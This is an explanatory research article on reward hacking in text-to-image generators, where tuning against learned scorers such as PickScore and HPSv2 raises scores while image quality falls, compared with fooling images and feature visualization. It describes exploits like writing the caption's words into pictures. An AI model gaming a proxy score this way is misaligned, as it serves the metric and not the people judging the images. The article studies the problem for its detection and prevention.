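# Reward hacking in image generation compared with fooling images and feature visualization

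## Image generators and the learned scorers they are trained against

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that makes a picture from a short written description, the prompt, and a sample of random noise. Developers first train it on captioned images, mostly from the web. Many then tune it to raise the scores its pictures get from a separate model, the scorer. The scorer is a stand-in for human judgement, and past some point the scores can keep rising while the pictures get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

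Reward hacking in image generation resembles two older phenomena in computer vision. A fooling image is one that a network scores highly for some concept, such as a guitar, though people see no guitar in it. A feature visualization is an image that a researcher optimizes to excite a chosen part of a network, to find out what that part responds to. All three result from a search for images that produce a high value in a network. They differ in the purpose of the search and in what it can change, so comparing them requires the details of generators, scorers and tuning algorithms.

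### From noise to an image

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models. A diffusion model learns to undo damage: training adds noise to real images and the network learns to take it out again, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, write the noisy image as $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$. Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and the step number $t$ sets the mixture. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image, the step number and the prompt $c$, and training minimizes the squared error of its guess at the noise:

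$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$$

Generation starts from pure noise, $x_T$. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the sampler removes part of it. Clark and colleagues' experiments use 50 steps. The network usually runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two outputs so that the image fits the prompt more closely. Stable Diffusion, the open generator used in much of this research, runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the final result into pixels.

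Flow models predict a velocity instead of noise. *LaDi-RL* (2026) describes a training method that picks a point $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ on the straight line between a real image $x_0$ and a noise sample $x_1$. The network learns to output the direction of the line, $x_1 - x_0$. Generation starts from noise and follows the learned velocities back to an image in small steps. *OP-GRPO* (2026) describes the common Euler solver, in which each step is the velocity times a short interval. The solver adds no randomness, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the image.

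### CLIP and the scorers

Many scorers begin as CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One encoder turns images into vectors, and another does the same for text. For a batch of $N$ pairs ($N$ was 32,768), training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the vectors) of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. The resulting similarity score is a general measure of how well an image fits a text, but it only weakly predicts which of two images people prefer.

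The LAION aesthetic predictor is the simplest scorer built on CLIP. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, fitted a linear model to CLIP's image vectors to predict how much people said they liked an image, from 1 to 10. The ratings covered generated images, logos and amateur photographs. Deeper networks had slightly lower error, but Schuhmann kept the linear model because its top-ranked images looked best. The predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't penalize a beautiful image for showing the wrong thing. The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on images that this predictor had rated 5 or higher.

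PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) both use the prompt and learn from people's choices between two images. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) built a web app where users typed a prompt, received two images and picked the better one or declared a tie. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 583,747 of these judgements in less than an hour on eight GPUs. For HPSv2, Wu, Hao and colleagues (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023) hired 57 contractors and collected 798,090 choices over images from nine generators and some real photographs.

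Both teams train on the same loss. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer image $x_1$ to image $x_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{e^{s(x_1,c)}}{e^{s(x_1,c)} + e^{s(x_2,c)}} = \sigma\big(s(x_1,c) - s(x_2,c)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A score gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means the higher-scored image has about an 88% chance of being preferred. The loss is $-\log P$ for the choice people actually made, so training raises the preferred image's score relative to the other's. Adding the same amount to every image's score for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't fix the absolute level of a score. It also constrains the scorer only on the kinds of image that appear in the comparisons.

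*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a scorer on 136,892 compared pairs, using the logistic form of the loss. The scorer starts from BLIP, a different image-and-text network, which did better than CLIP in their tests. The scorer overfitted quickly, and they had to freeze part of the network to keep its accuracy up.

These scorers predict human choices about as well as another person would. HPSv2 agreed with people on 83.3% of its test pairs, while two people agreed with each other on 78.1% and one person agreed with the averaged ranking on 85.0%. PickScore's accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for human experts, though Kirstain and colleagues note that the experts did not know what the original user had in mind. Five of the nine generators in HPSv2's test were absent from its training data, so the result is some evidence that HPSv2 generalizes. But nobody had yet tuned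 any of those generators to raise their HPSv2 scores, so the test provides little evidence of how well HPSv2 predicts people's choices among images produced by such tuning.

Other scorers are not trained on preference data. Clark and colleagues ran an object detector, OWL-ViT, on each image and added up its confidence scores for the objects they had named and the areas of the boxes around them. A rule-based scorer can check whether a sign in the picture carries the requested words. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) had a vision-language model, LLaVA, describe the image, and used the similarity between the description and the prompt as the reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent scorers that ask such a model a question about the image and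 use the probability of a particular answer as the score.

| Scorer | Starting network | Human judgements of image quality | Uses the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ratings from 1 to 10 | no |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | choices by web-app users | yes |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | choices by contractors | yes |
| ImageReward | BLIP | rankings by trained annotators | yes |
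| OWL-ViT reward | object detector | none | only the named objects |
| LLaVA reward | vision-language model with CLIP's image encoder | none | yes |

The second column matters when one scorer is used to check another. PickScore and HPSv2 start from the same OpenCLIP network. OpenCLIP is an open replication of CLIP, and the network's training images were filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that this ties the OpenCLIP models closely to the original. LLaVA also uses CLIP's image encoder. So at least four of the six scorers in the table trace back to OpenAI's CLIP and may share its mistakes.

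### Sending the score's gradient into the weights

A scorer is usually a neural network, so calculus gives the direction in which each pixel would have to change for the score to rise. The chain rule carries that direction further back, through the decoder and the denoising steps, into the generator's weights $\theta$. Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, does exactly this to maximize the average score

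$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[r(\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T), c)\big]$$

Each training round generates an image from a prompt and a noise sample, scores it, computes the gradient of the score through all 50 generation steps, and adjusts the trainable weights slightly to raise the score. To save memory, the method freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, a technique known as LoRA.

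Computing the gradient through all the sampling steps was a poor choice. DRaFT-K computes it through only the last $K$ steps, and $K = 1$ gave the most reward for the computation spent. Clark and colleagues found that gradients explode as $K$ grows, which probably explains this result. Although the gradient comes from a single step when $K = 1$, every step uses the updated weights, so training affects the whole sampling process.

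ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published with ImageReward, came slightly earlier. It runs the denoising without gradients up to a randomly chosen late step, between steps 30 and 40 of 40. It then predicts the finished image in a single step, scores the prediction and backpropagates through that single step. Xu and colleagues chose late steps because ImageReward's scores did not separate good generations from bad ones much earlier. They also mix in the original training loss to slow overfitting.

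Xu and colleagues report that using only the last step made training very unstable and gave bad results. But Clark and colleagues show that ReFL restricted to the last step is the same algorithm as DRaFT-1, which slightly beat ReFL in their experiments. Neither group isolated the cause of this discrepancy. Their training set-ups differed, so the choice of step may not explain it.

### Rewarding whole trajectories

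Some scorers have no usable gradient. The size of a compressed image file is one example, if an ordinary compression program does the measuring. Black and colleagues' method, DDPO, needs only the number. It treats denoising as a sequence of decisions: the state is the current noisy image with the prompt and step number, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives once, at the end. Each action is a draw from a bell curve whose centre the network computes, so the probability of every step is known exactly. That allows the classic policy-gradient estimate:

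$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big]$$

The update makes every step that led to a high-scoring image more likely, in proportion to the score. A second version reuses each batch of images for several updates. Slightly older weights produced those images, so it applies a correction, clipped to keep each update from going too far. Ignoring the scorer's gradients makes learning slower. DRaFT, which uses them, learned more than 200 times faster on the aesthetic predictor.

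Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has largely replaced DDPO for training image generators. It comes from DeepSeekMath, a paper on language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO removes the second network that older methods train to predict the expected reward.

1. Generate a group of $G$ images from one prompt.
2. Score them, giving $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
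3. Turn each score into an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group.
4. Make the steps behind images with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with DDPO's clipping. Most versions also subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference model, which is the generator as it was before tuning.

If four images score 26, 27, 28 and 31, their advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 27.8, 27.9, 28.0 and 28.3 would give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation gives small differences in score the same weight in training as large ones, whether or not anyone could see those differences in the images.

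Flow models need an extra step, because their sampler is deterministic and GRPO learns by comparing varied attempts. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) replaces the deterministic equation with one that adds random noise during sampling. Training became much less efficient when less noise was added.

### Changing only the starting noise

DOODL, a method that Clark and colleagues compare with their own, keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise $x_T$ instead, using gradients backpropagated all the way to that noise. It needs no training phase, but the search has to start again for every prompt. Of the three approaches, this is the closest to feature visualization because it optimizes one image at a time.

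A milder way to optimize against a scorer is to generate images from many noise samples and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues did this with PickScore, also varying the wording of the prompt, and raters preferred the selected images to the plain generator's output 71.4% of the time. The score is therefore a useful guide under light optimization.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

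The scorer $\tilde{R}$ is a proxy for the true reward $R$, the quality people actually care about. A policy $\pi$ is a generator, and $J(\pi, R)$ is the average true reward of its images. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. This definition is so strict that, if every randomized policy counts, a proxy passes only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or rates them all equally.

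Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more practical definition, tied to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference model's own outputs. Otherwise the negative of the true reward would count as a hacked proxy, when it was never a sensible proxy to begin with. The proxy is then hackable if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde{R})$$

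In reward hacking, a policy that is best under the proxy reward is worse than the reference model under the true reward. The two rewards are correlated on the images the reference model tends to produce, but optimization can move the generator toward other images, where the correlation may not hold. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same inequality to image generators.

The numbers below are invented, to show the typical shape.

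| Tuning steps | Average score | Raters who prefer the tuned image to the reference model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 50% |
| 500 | 28.1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 29.0 | 68% |
| 2,000 | 30.2 | 57% |
| 4,000 | 31.4 | 34% |

Of the checkpoints shown, quality is highest at 1,000 steps, and all training after that is overoptimization. At 2,000 steps the generator is still better than it was before tuning, so it does not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold for reward hacking. At 4,000 steps it meets the threshold because it is worse than it was before tuning. In practice, researchers use "reward hacking" more loosely, for any stretch of training where the score rises and quality falls.

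Nobody can fully measure the true reward for a real generator, because it would be people's verdict on every image the generator might make. Xu and colleagues call human evaluation the touchstone, but tuning needs a score for each image, and human evaluation is too slow and expensive at that scale. People also disagree. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. It therefore takes more judgements to tell which generator is better when two are close in quality.

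Researchers ask people to judge a sample of images, usually at the end of training. During training, they track held-out scorers, which are not used to train the generator. Hong and colleagues tracked eight metrics while training on one or two. If the training score rises while the held-out scores fall, training has probably gone wrong. If they all rise, that is weaker evidence that training is going well, particularly when the scorers are derived from the same CLIP model. Laidlaw and colleagues encountered the limit of this approach with language models. They used a larger reward model as the true reward, but did not train a policy on it for comparison because it could also be hacked with enough optimization.

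## How fooling images and feature visualizations are made

Tuning a generator searches for high-scoring images indirectly, by changing the weights that produce them. Activation maximization is a more direct search. It leaves a network's weights alone and changes the pixels of one image until some value in the network is as high as possible. Both fooling images and feature visualizations come from this procedure, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write as

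$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation. It may be the output of one neuron, the score for a class such as "bell pepper", or CLIP's similarity between the image and a caption. $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. The search usually starts from random noise and takes small steps along the gradient:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

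Researchers could instead search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate a neuron most. But if the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, they can't tell whether the neuron responds to the bird or to the branch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that optimization separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. In practice, the images optimization produces depend heavily on the penalty.

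### Why a search without a penalty returns noise

With $R = 0$, the search succeeds but produces a useless picture. Nguyen and colleagues maximized the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close copy of the early image classifier AlexNet. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but people see only high-frequency static. If the search starts from a photograph, it can easily produce an adversarial example, an image with changes too slight to notice that still gets a completely different label.

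Noise is an easy solution because tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in activation. If the activation is roughly linear near the current image, with gradient $g$, then changing every pixel value by a small amount $\delta$, up or down according to the sign of $g$, raises the activation by $\delta \sum_i |g_i|$. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average $|g_i|$ is 0.01 (an invented figure) and $\delta$ is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the activation rises by about 15. For a classifier, a rise of 15 in one class's score multiplies the odds of that class by more than three million. The signs of $g$ vary from pixel to pixel, so the change looks like static. Drawing a pepper would also raise the activation, but it would require coordinated changes to thousands of pixels, and nothing in the objective favours coordination.

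The network's design adds to the problem. Many image networks shrink the image as they process it, by pooling neighbouring values or moving their filters several pixels at a time. Olah and colleagues show that both operations leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They consider this an important part of the explanation, though they say nobody fully understands why the patterns form.

Training does little to prevent this, because a classifier that learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, only has to separate the classes in its training set. It can assign a huge region of image space to "bell pepper" even though photographs of peppers occupy a tiny part of that region. The preference scorers have the same weakness on images unlike those people compared for their training.

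### The fooling-image experiments

This account was the leading hypothesis of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), which introduced the term "fooling images". They had hoped to produce recognizable pictures. They used the networks LeNet, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

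Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. It keeps the best image found so far for each class, picks one at random, mutates it, and replaces the stored image for any class where the mutated one scores higher. They encoded the images in two ways. The direct encoding mutates pixel values independently. The indirect encoding evolves a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. CPPNs tend to produce symmetry and repetition, and people had already used them to evolve recognizable pictures on the website PicBreeder by choosing the ones they liked.

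| Images | Network | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved, direct encoding | LeNet | 200 | 99.99% |
| Evolved, CPPN encoding | LeNet | 200 | 99.99% |
| Evolved, direct encoding | AlexNet | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Evolved, CPPN encoding | AlexNet | 5,000 | 88.11% |
| Real photographs | AlexNet | none | 60.3% |

The median for real photographs includes those that AlexNet misclassified. The median for correctly classified photographs was 86.7%, so the CPPN images scored about as well as a typical photograph from that group. Direct encoding mostly failed on ImageNet, but it still produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. Gradient ascent on the pixels was more reliable and reached 99.99% confidence with images that were mostly unrecognizable.

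The CPPN images shared some features with their target classes. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element many times. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition contributed to the score.

Many of the images also fooled networks that were not used in the search. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, though both gave that label at least 99% confidence for only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, gave the same top label to about a fifth. Searching against the average confidence of three networks was harder but still possible. After 4,000 generations, the median average confidence was 65.2%,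 and 231 classes had an image with at least 90%.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to make the network resist fooling images by adding a class for them, retraining the network and running the search again. On MNIST they repeated this up to a fifteenth network. The median confidence of new fooling images dropped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it was 99.15% for the fifteenth. On ImageNet, a single round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect the retraining worked better there because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder images in the fooling class. It had learned what CPPN images look like in general, whether or not they show anything, so the lower median is little evidence that it resists other kinds of fooling image.

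Newer networks have the same problem. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) starts from a blank canvas, changes one colour channel of one pixel at a time, and keeps a change only if it raises the image's similarity to a target, such as CLIP's vector for a caption. The search uses only the similarity score, without gradients or weights, and reaches high similarity with images that are still nearly blank.

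### Penalties on roughness

An image prior is any constraint or penalty that keeps the optimized image similar to natural images. The simplest prior shrinks every pixel value slightly toward the average at each step. When Nguyen and colleagues added this to gradient ascent, the images became more recognizable and the average confidence fell to 98.6%.

Most noise consists of sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so a more targeted penalty measures those. Total variation adds up their sizes:

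$$TV(x) = \int \|\nabla x\|\, du$$

where $\nabla x$ is the rate at which brightness changes from place to place, and the integral runs over positions $u$ in the image. Others blur the image a little after each step. This amounts to a penalty as well, as Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain: it corresponds to the same integral with $\|\nabla x\|$ squared.

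The squared penalty and total variation differ in how much they penalize soft edges. If brightness rises by 1 from one pixel to the next, both penalties are 1. If it rises by 0.1 over each of ten pixels, total variation is still 1, but the squared penalty is only 0.1. Blurring, which reduces the squared penalty, therefore favours soft edges, while total variation does not. A third option is to blur the gradient instead of the image. Each update is then blurred only once, whereas blurring the image softens old details again at every step.

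These penalties are still used. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values to visualize features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into more interpretable parts. But smoothness doesn't guarantee that a change in the score is visible in the picture. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) describes a gradient search with a total-variation penalty that moved images far in CLIP's vector space while barely changing how they looked. The search was designed to make small changes and covered only a few images, so it shows that smooth adversarial examples of CLIP exist, but not how common they are.

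### Random shifts and rotations

Another approach requires the image to keep its activation when something moves it slightly. Before each step, the program applies a random transformation $\tau$, so the search maximizes an average:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big]$$

Unlike an eye or a wheel, a noise pattern often depends on exact pixel positions and loses its effect after a small shift. Olah and colleagues therefore transform the image at each of 2,560 steps. They shift it by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels.

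Neither transformations nor smoothing gives the picture an overall layout. Images often contain several ostrich heads without bodies, because adding another head raises the "ostrich" activation just as well as completing the first bird. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, reduce this repetition by updating pixels near the centre more often than those at the edge. They also replace the random starting image with an average of 15 similar photographs. Different averages produce different images for the same neuron. For "grocery store", one start led to rows of produce and another to a shopfront. The network gave some of these pictures a higher confidence for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store". With no penalty and a random start, the search would easily have produced an image with the highest confidence for the target class.

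### Searching in frequency space

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and the Fourier transform gives the strength and position of each wave. Olah and colleagues optimize these values instead of the pixels. They rescale the frequencies to have equal energy and remove the usual correlations between colours. This makes broad changes quicker and fine ripples slower.

Preconditioning changes the route the search takes. Every image is still available and has the same activation as before, so the best possible image is unchanged. Even so, the results look much better. Olah and colleagues aren't certain whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different solutions.

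On newer networks the ripples return. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that Fourier visualizations of a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. They saw no such excess in older networks. Their method, MACO, forbids it outright. It writes each coefficient as a magnitude $r$, the strength of the wave, and a phase $\varphi$, its position. It fixes $r$ at the average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phase:

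$$x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r e^{i\varphi^*}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. The choice rests on experiments in psychology in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only random crops and added noise on top.

Fel and colleagues removed these aids one at a time. Removing the crops raised the class score from about 5.1 to 8.2, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7. As the score rose, the images moved further from real photographs of the class, even with the magnitudes fixed.

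In a study with 174 participants, MACO's images helped people guess which of two partly covered photographs would activate a network more. Fourier visualizations gave no significant advantage over no visualization. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO as one step in producing explanations in words. However, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that MACO still produces highly repetitive patterns on modern networks. Their method adjusts an image until the distribution of activations inside the network matches that of real photographs, instead of maximizing the activation. This penalizes images that repeat one feature many times, because real photographs rarely do.

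### A generator as the prior

The strongest priors are learned. A method called DGN-AM, which Nguyen and colleagues describe in their survey, trains a generator $G$ to turn a list of 4,096 numbers, the code $h$, into a realistic image. It then searches for the best code:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a(G(h)) - R(h)\big)$$

The search can only return images that the generator can make. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, which avoids the static that results when pixels change without coordination. DOODL, which adjusts a diffusion model's starting noise, has the same structure, with the noise as the code and a scorer in place of the neuron. *DEXTER* (2025) uses a frozen Stable Diffusion as the generator and optimizes its text prompt so that the resulting image activates chosen neurons of a classifier.

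When the picture shows a well-formed candle, the candle's shape may come from the network under study or from the generator, and Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the two. One experiment in the survey suggests that this ambiguity has limits. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, and DGN-AM's images for it also had swapped colours, so the generator had not imposed ordinary colours on them. But this was a single test, and colour is easier to carry over than shape.

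Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a scale by the strength of their prior. With no prior, the search produces an adversarial pattern. At the other end, the search only picks from existing photographs, which reintroduces accidental correlations in the dataset. Offert (2017), in *I know it when I see it*, calls regularization a "pre-interpretation" of the network. There is a separate dispute about whether visualizations reveal what a network has learned.

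### Direct Ascent Synthesis

The networks in most of these experiments are classifiers. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, apply the procedure to CLIP, the starting point for many scorers. Their method produces recognizable pictures from a caption with no generator at all. It expresses the image as a sum of components at many resolutions:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r \in \rho} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

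Each $P_r$ is a colour image of $r \times r$ pixels. The resolutions in $\rho$ run from 1 × 1, which is a single colour for the whole picture, to 224 × 224. The program enlarges every component to full size and adds them up. The $\tanh$ function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the formula always gives valid pixel values between 0 and 1.

The score is CLIP's similarity between the image and the caption. At each step, the program does the following:

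1. It builds the image from the components at 336 × 336 pixels, which leaves room for shifts.
2. It makes 32 copies, each with a random shift of up to 56 pixels in either direction and random pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
3. It scores the copies with three CLIP models, one from OpenAI and two OpenCLIP versions trained on different datasets, and averages the gradients.
4. It updates all the components at once by plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.2.

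The method runs for 100 steps, which take seconds on one GPU, and then crops the image to its central 224 × 224 pixels. Its example images include a volcanic eruption in Iceland, Cambridge on a winter night and recognizable national flags. When it is given CLIP's vector for an existing picture instead of a caption, it recovers the picture's main contents and style, although the vector has only 512 numbers.

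The formula still allows every noisy image, since the 224 × 224 component could produce any of them by itself, with all the others at zero. But it changes how fast the search moves in different directions. The gradient for the 1 × 1 component is roughly the sum of the gradients for all the pixels, so gradients that agree across the picture add up and gradients that alternate in sign cancel out. Coarse structure therefore grows faster than fine noise, and the search stops after 100 steps. This is preconditioning again, close to the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues. Fort and Whitaker say that they lack a complete theory of why their method works so well.

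Fort and Whitaker's ablation compares three images. Optimizing the pixels directly gives adversarial noise. Adding the random shifts, the pixel noise and the three CLIP models gives some structure but no coherent scene. The full method, which also uses components at many resolutions, gives a natural-looking image. From looking at examples, without measuring the differences, they conclude that the random changes and the components are both needed, whereas the second and third CLIP models help only marginally. They also found that some CLIP models made very poor generators, for no obvious reason.

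As further evidence, they give the power spectrum, which measures how much of an image's variation lies at each spatial frequency $f$. Power falls off roughly as $1/f^2$ in their images, as it does in photographs, which confirms that the high-frequency noise is gone. The spectrum can't show that the pictures make sense, because it ignores phase, which carries the outlines of objects.

One kind of exploit survived all of this. CLIP gives a high similarity to a picture that contains the caption's words in writing, so the search tends to write them. To prevent it, Fort and Whitaker added a second target, the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", with a negative weight:

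$$\cos(f(I), u_{\text{caption}}) - 0.3\,\cos(f(I), u_{\text{OCR}})$$

where $f(I)$ is CLIP's vector for the image and each $u$ is its vector for a text. For some prompts they raised the weight to 0.6. Lettering is smooth, keeps its shape when shifted and appears in plenty of real photographs, so a prior that removes static has no reason to remove it. Somebody had to notice the writing and name it.

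### Reward tuning as activation maximization

All these priors are attempts to describe which images are natural, and a text-to-image generator is a far better description than any of them. Tuning with a KL penalty uses the generator in exactly this role. For one prompt, let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability that the reference model produces image $x$, and $r(x)$ the score. The tuned distribution $p$ should maximize

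$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[\log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\Big]$$

The second expectation is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its price. Now define a new distribution, with $Z$ as the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

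$$J(p) = -\beta\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is $p = p^*$. He and colleagues use this standard result to analyse reward hacking. Taking the logarithm of $p^*$ and multiplying by $\beta$ shows which image is the most probable one, the mode:

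$$\arg\max_x p^*(x) = \arg\max_x \big(r(x) + \beta \log p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

This is activation maximization with the scorer's output as the activation and $R(x) = -\beta \log p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ as the penalty, which is large for images that the reference model would very rarely make. The older priors fit the same formula with cruder estimates of an image's probability, as Nguyen and colleagues point out for several of them.

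| Penalty | Implied probability of an image |
|---|---|
| none | the same for every image |
| shrinking pixel values | a bell curve around the average image |
| total variation | falls exponentially with roughness |
| KL penalty in tuning | the reference model's own probability |

When $\beta$ is near zero, the penalty is negligible and the mode is the image that scores highest, as in the unpenalized search, but when $\beta$ is very large, the score has little effect on the mode.

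Between these extremes, $\beta$ determines how much extra score makes up for a lower probability under the reference model. Suppose an exploit scores 0.7 higher than an honest image, but the reference model is 1,000 times less likely to produce it. By the formula for $p^*$, the tuned model is $e^{0.7/\beta}/1000$ times as likely to produce the exploit as the honest image. At $\beta = 0.1$ this ratio is about 1.1, so the two images are almost equally likely. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 raises the ratio to about 1,200. Written words in the picture may be an exploit that incurs only a small penalty, because a generator trained on web images has seen many signs and captions. How well such penalties work in practice has to be tested on tuned generators.

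### Where the correspondence breaks down

Activation maximization returns one image, whereas tuning produces a distribution, whose mode can be very unlike its samples. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 150,528 dimensions has its mode where every value is zero, which as an image would be plain grey. Its samples look like random static, and nearly all of them lie at a distance of about 388 from the mode. Similarly, a tuned generator might almost never produce the image that maximizes $r(x) + \beta \log p_{\text{ref}}(x)$. An exploit dominates the generator's output if the exploiting images together have most of the probability, which depends on both how many there are and how high they score.

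Some feature visualization methods narrow this gap by adding random noise at every step. Nguyen and colleagues show that the search then approximately draws samples from $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the target class. Up to a constant, this is the tuned distribution $p^*$ with $r(x) = \log p(y \mid x)$ and $\beta = 1$. A small $\beta$ also narrows the gap, by making the tuned model more like the search. In a toy experiment by He and colleagues, a weak KL penalty made the tuned model collapse onto some of the high-reward regions and miss the others.

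The derivation also assumes a KL penalty and a search that reaches the optimum, and real tuning may have neither. DRaFT's basic objective contains only the score. Its images stay natural because training starts from the reference model's weights and stops after a limited number of steps. The nearest equivalent in feature visualization is the choice of starting image, which influences the result without changing which image would score highest.

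The largest difference is that the derivation treats each prompt separately, as though the generator could adopt the ideal distribution for "a red bicycle" without changing its images for "a bowl of soup". A feature visualization does start afresh for each target, but in tuning every prompt shares the same weights, so an update that raises the score for one prompt changes the images for others. This probably favours exploits that work on many prompts. A change in colour or texture can raise the score of almost any picture the generator makes, while static that depends on the exact pixels of one picture is hard to reuse.

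## The view that reward hacking is an adversarial attack by the generator

Some researchers explain reward hacking as an adversarial attack by the tuned generator, even though static may be hard to reuse across prompts. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that a small change to an image in certain directions raises a learned scorer's score a lot without improving the image. Tuning moves the generator's images in whatever direction raises the score fastest, which will often be one of these directions. If they are right, an exploit need not match anything that people preferred in the scorer's training data.

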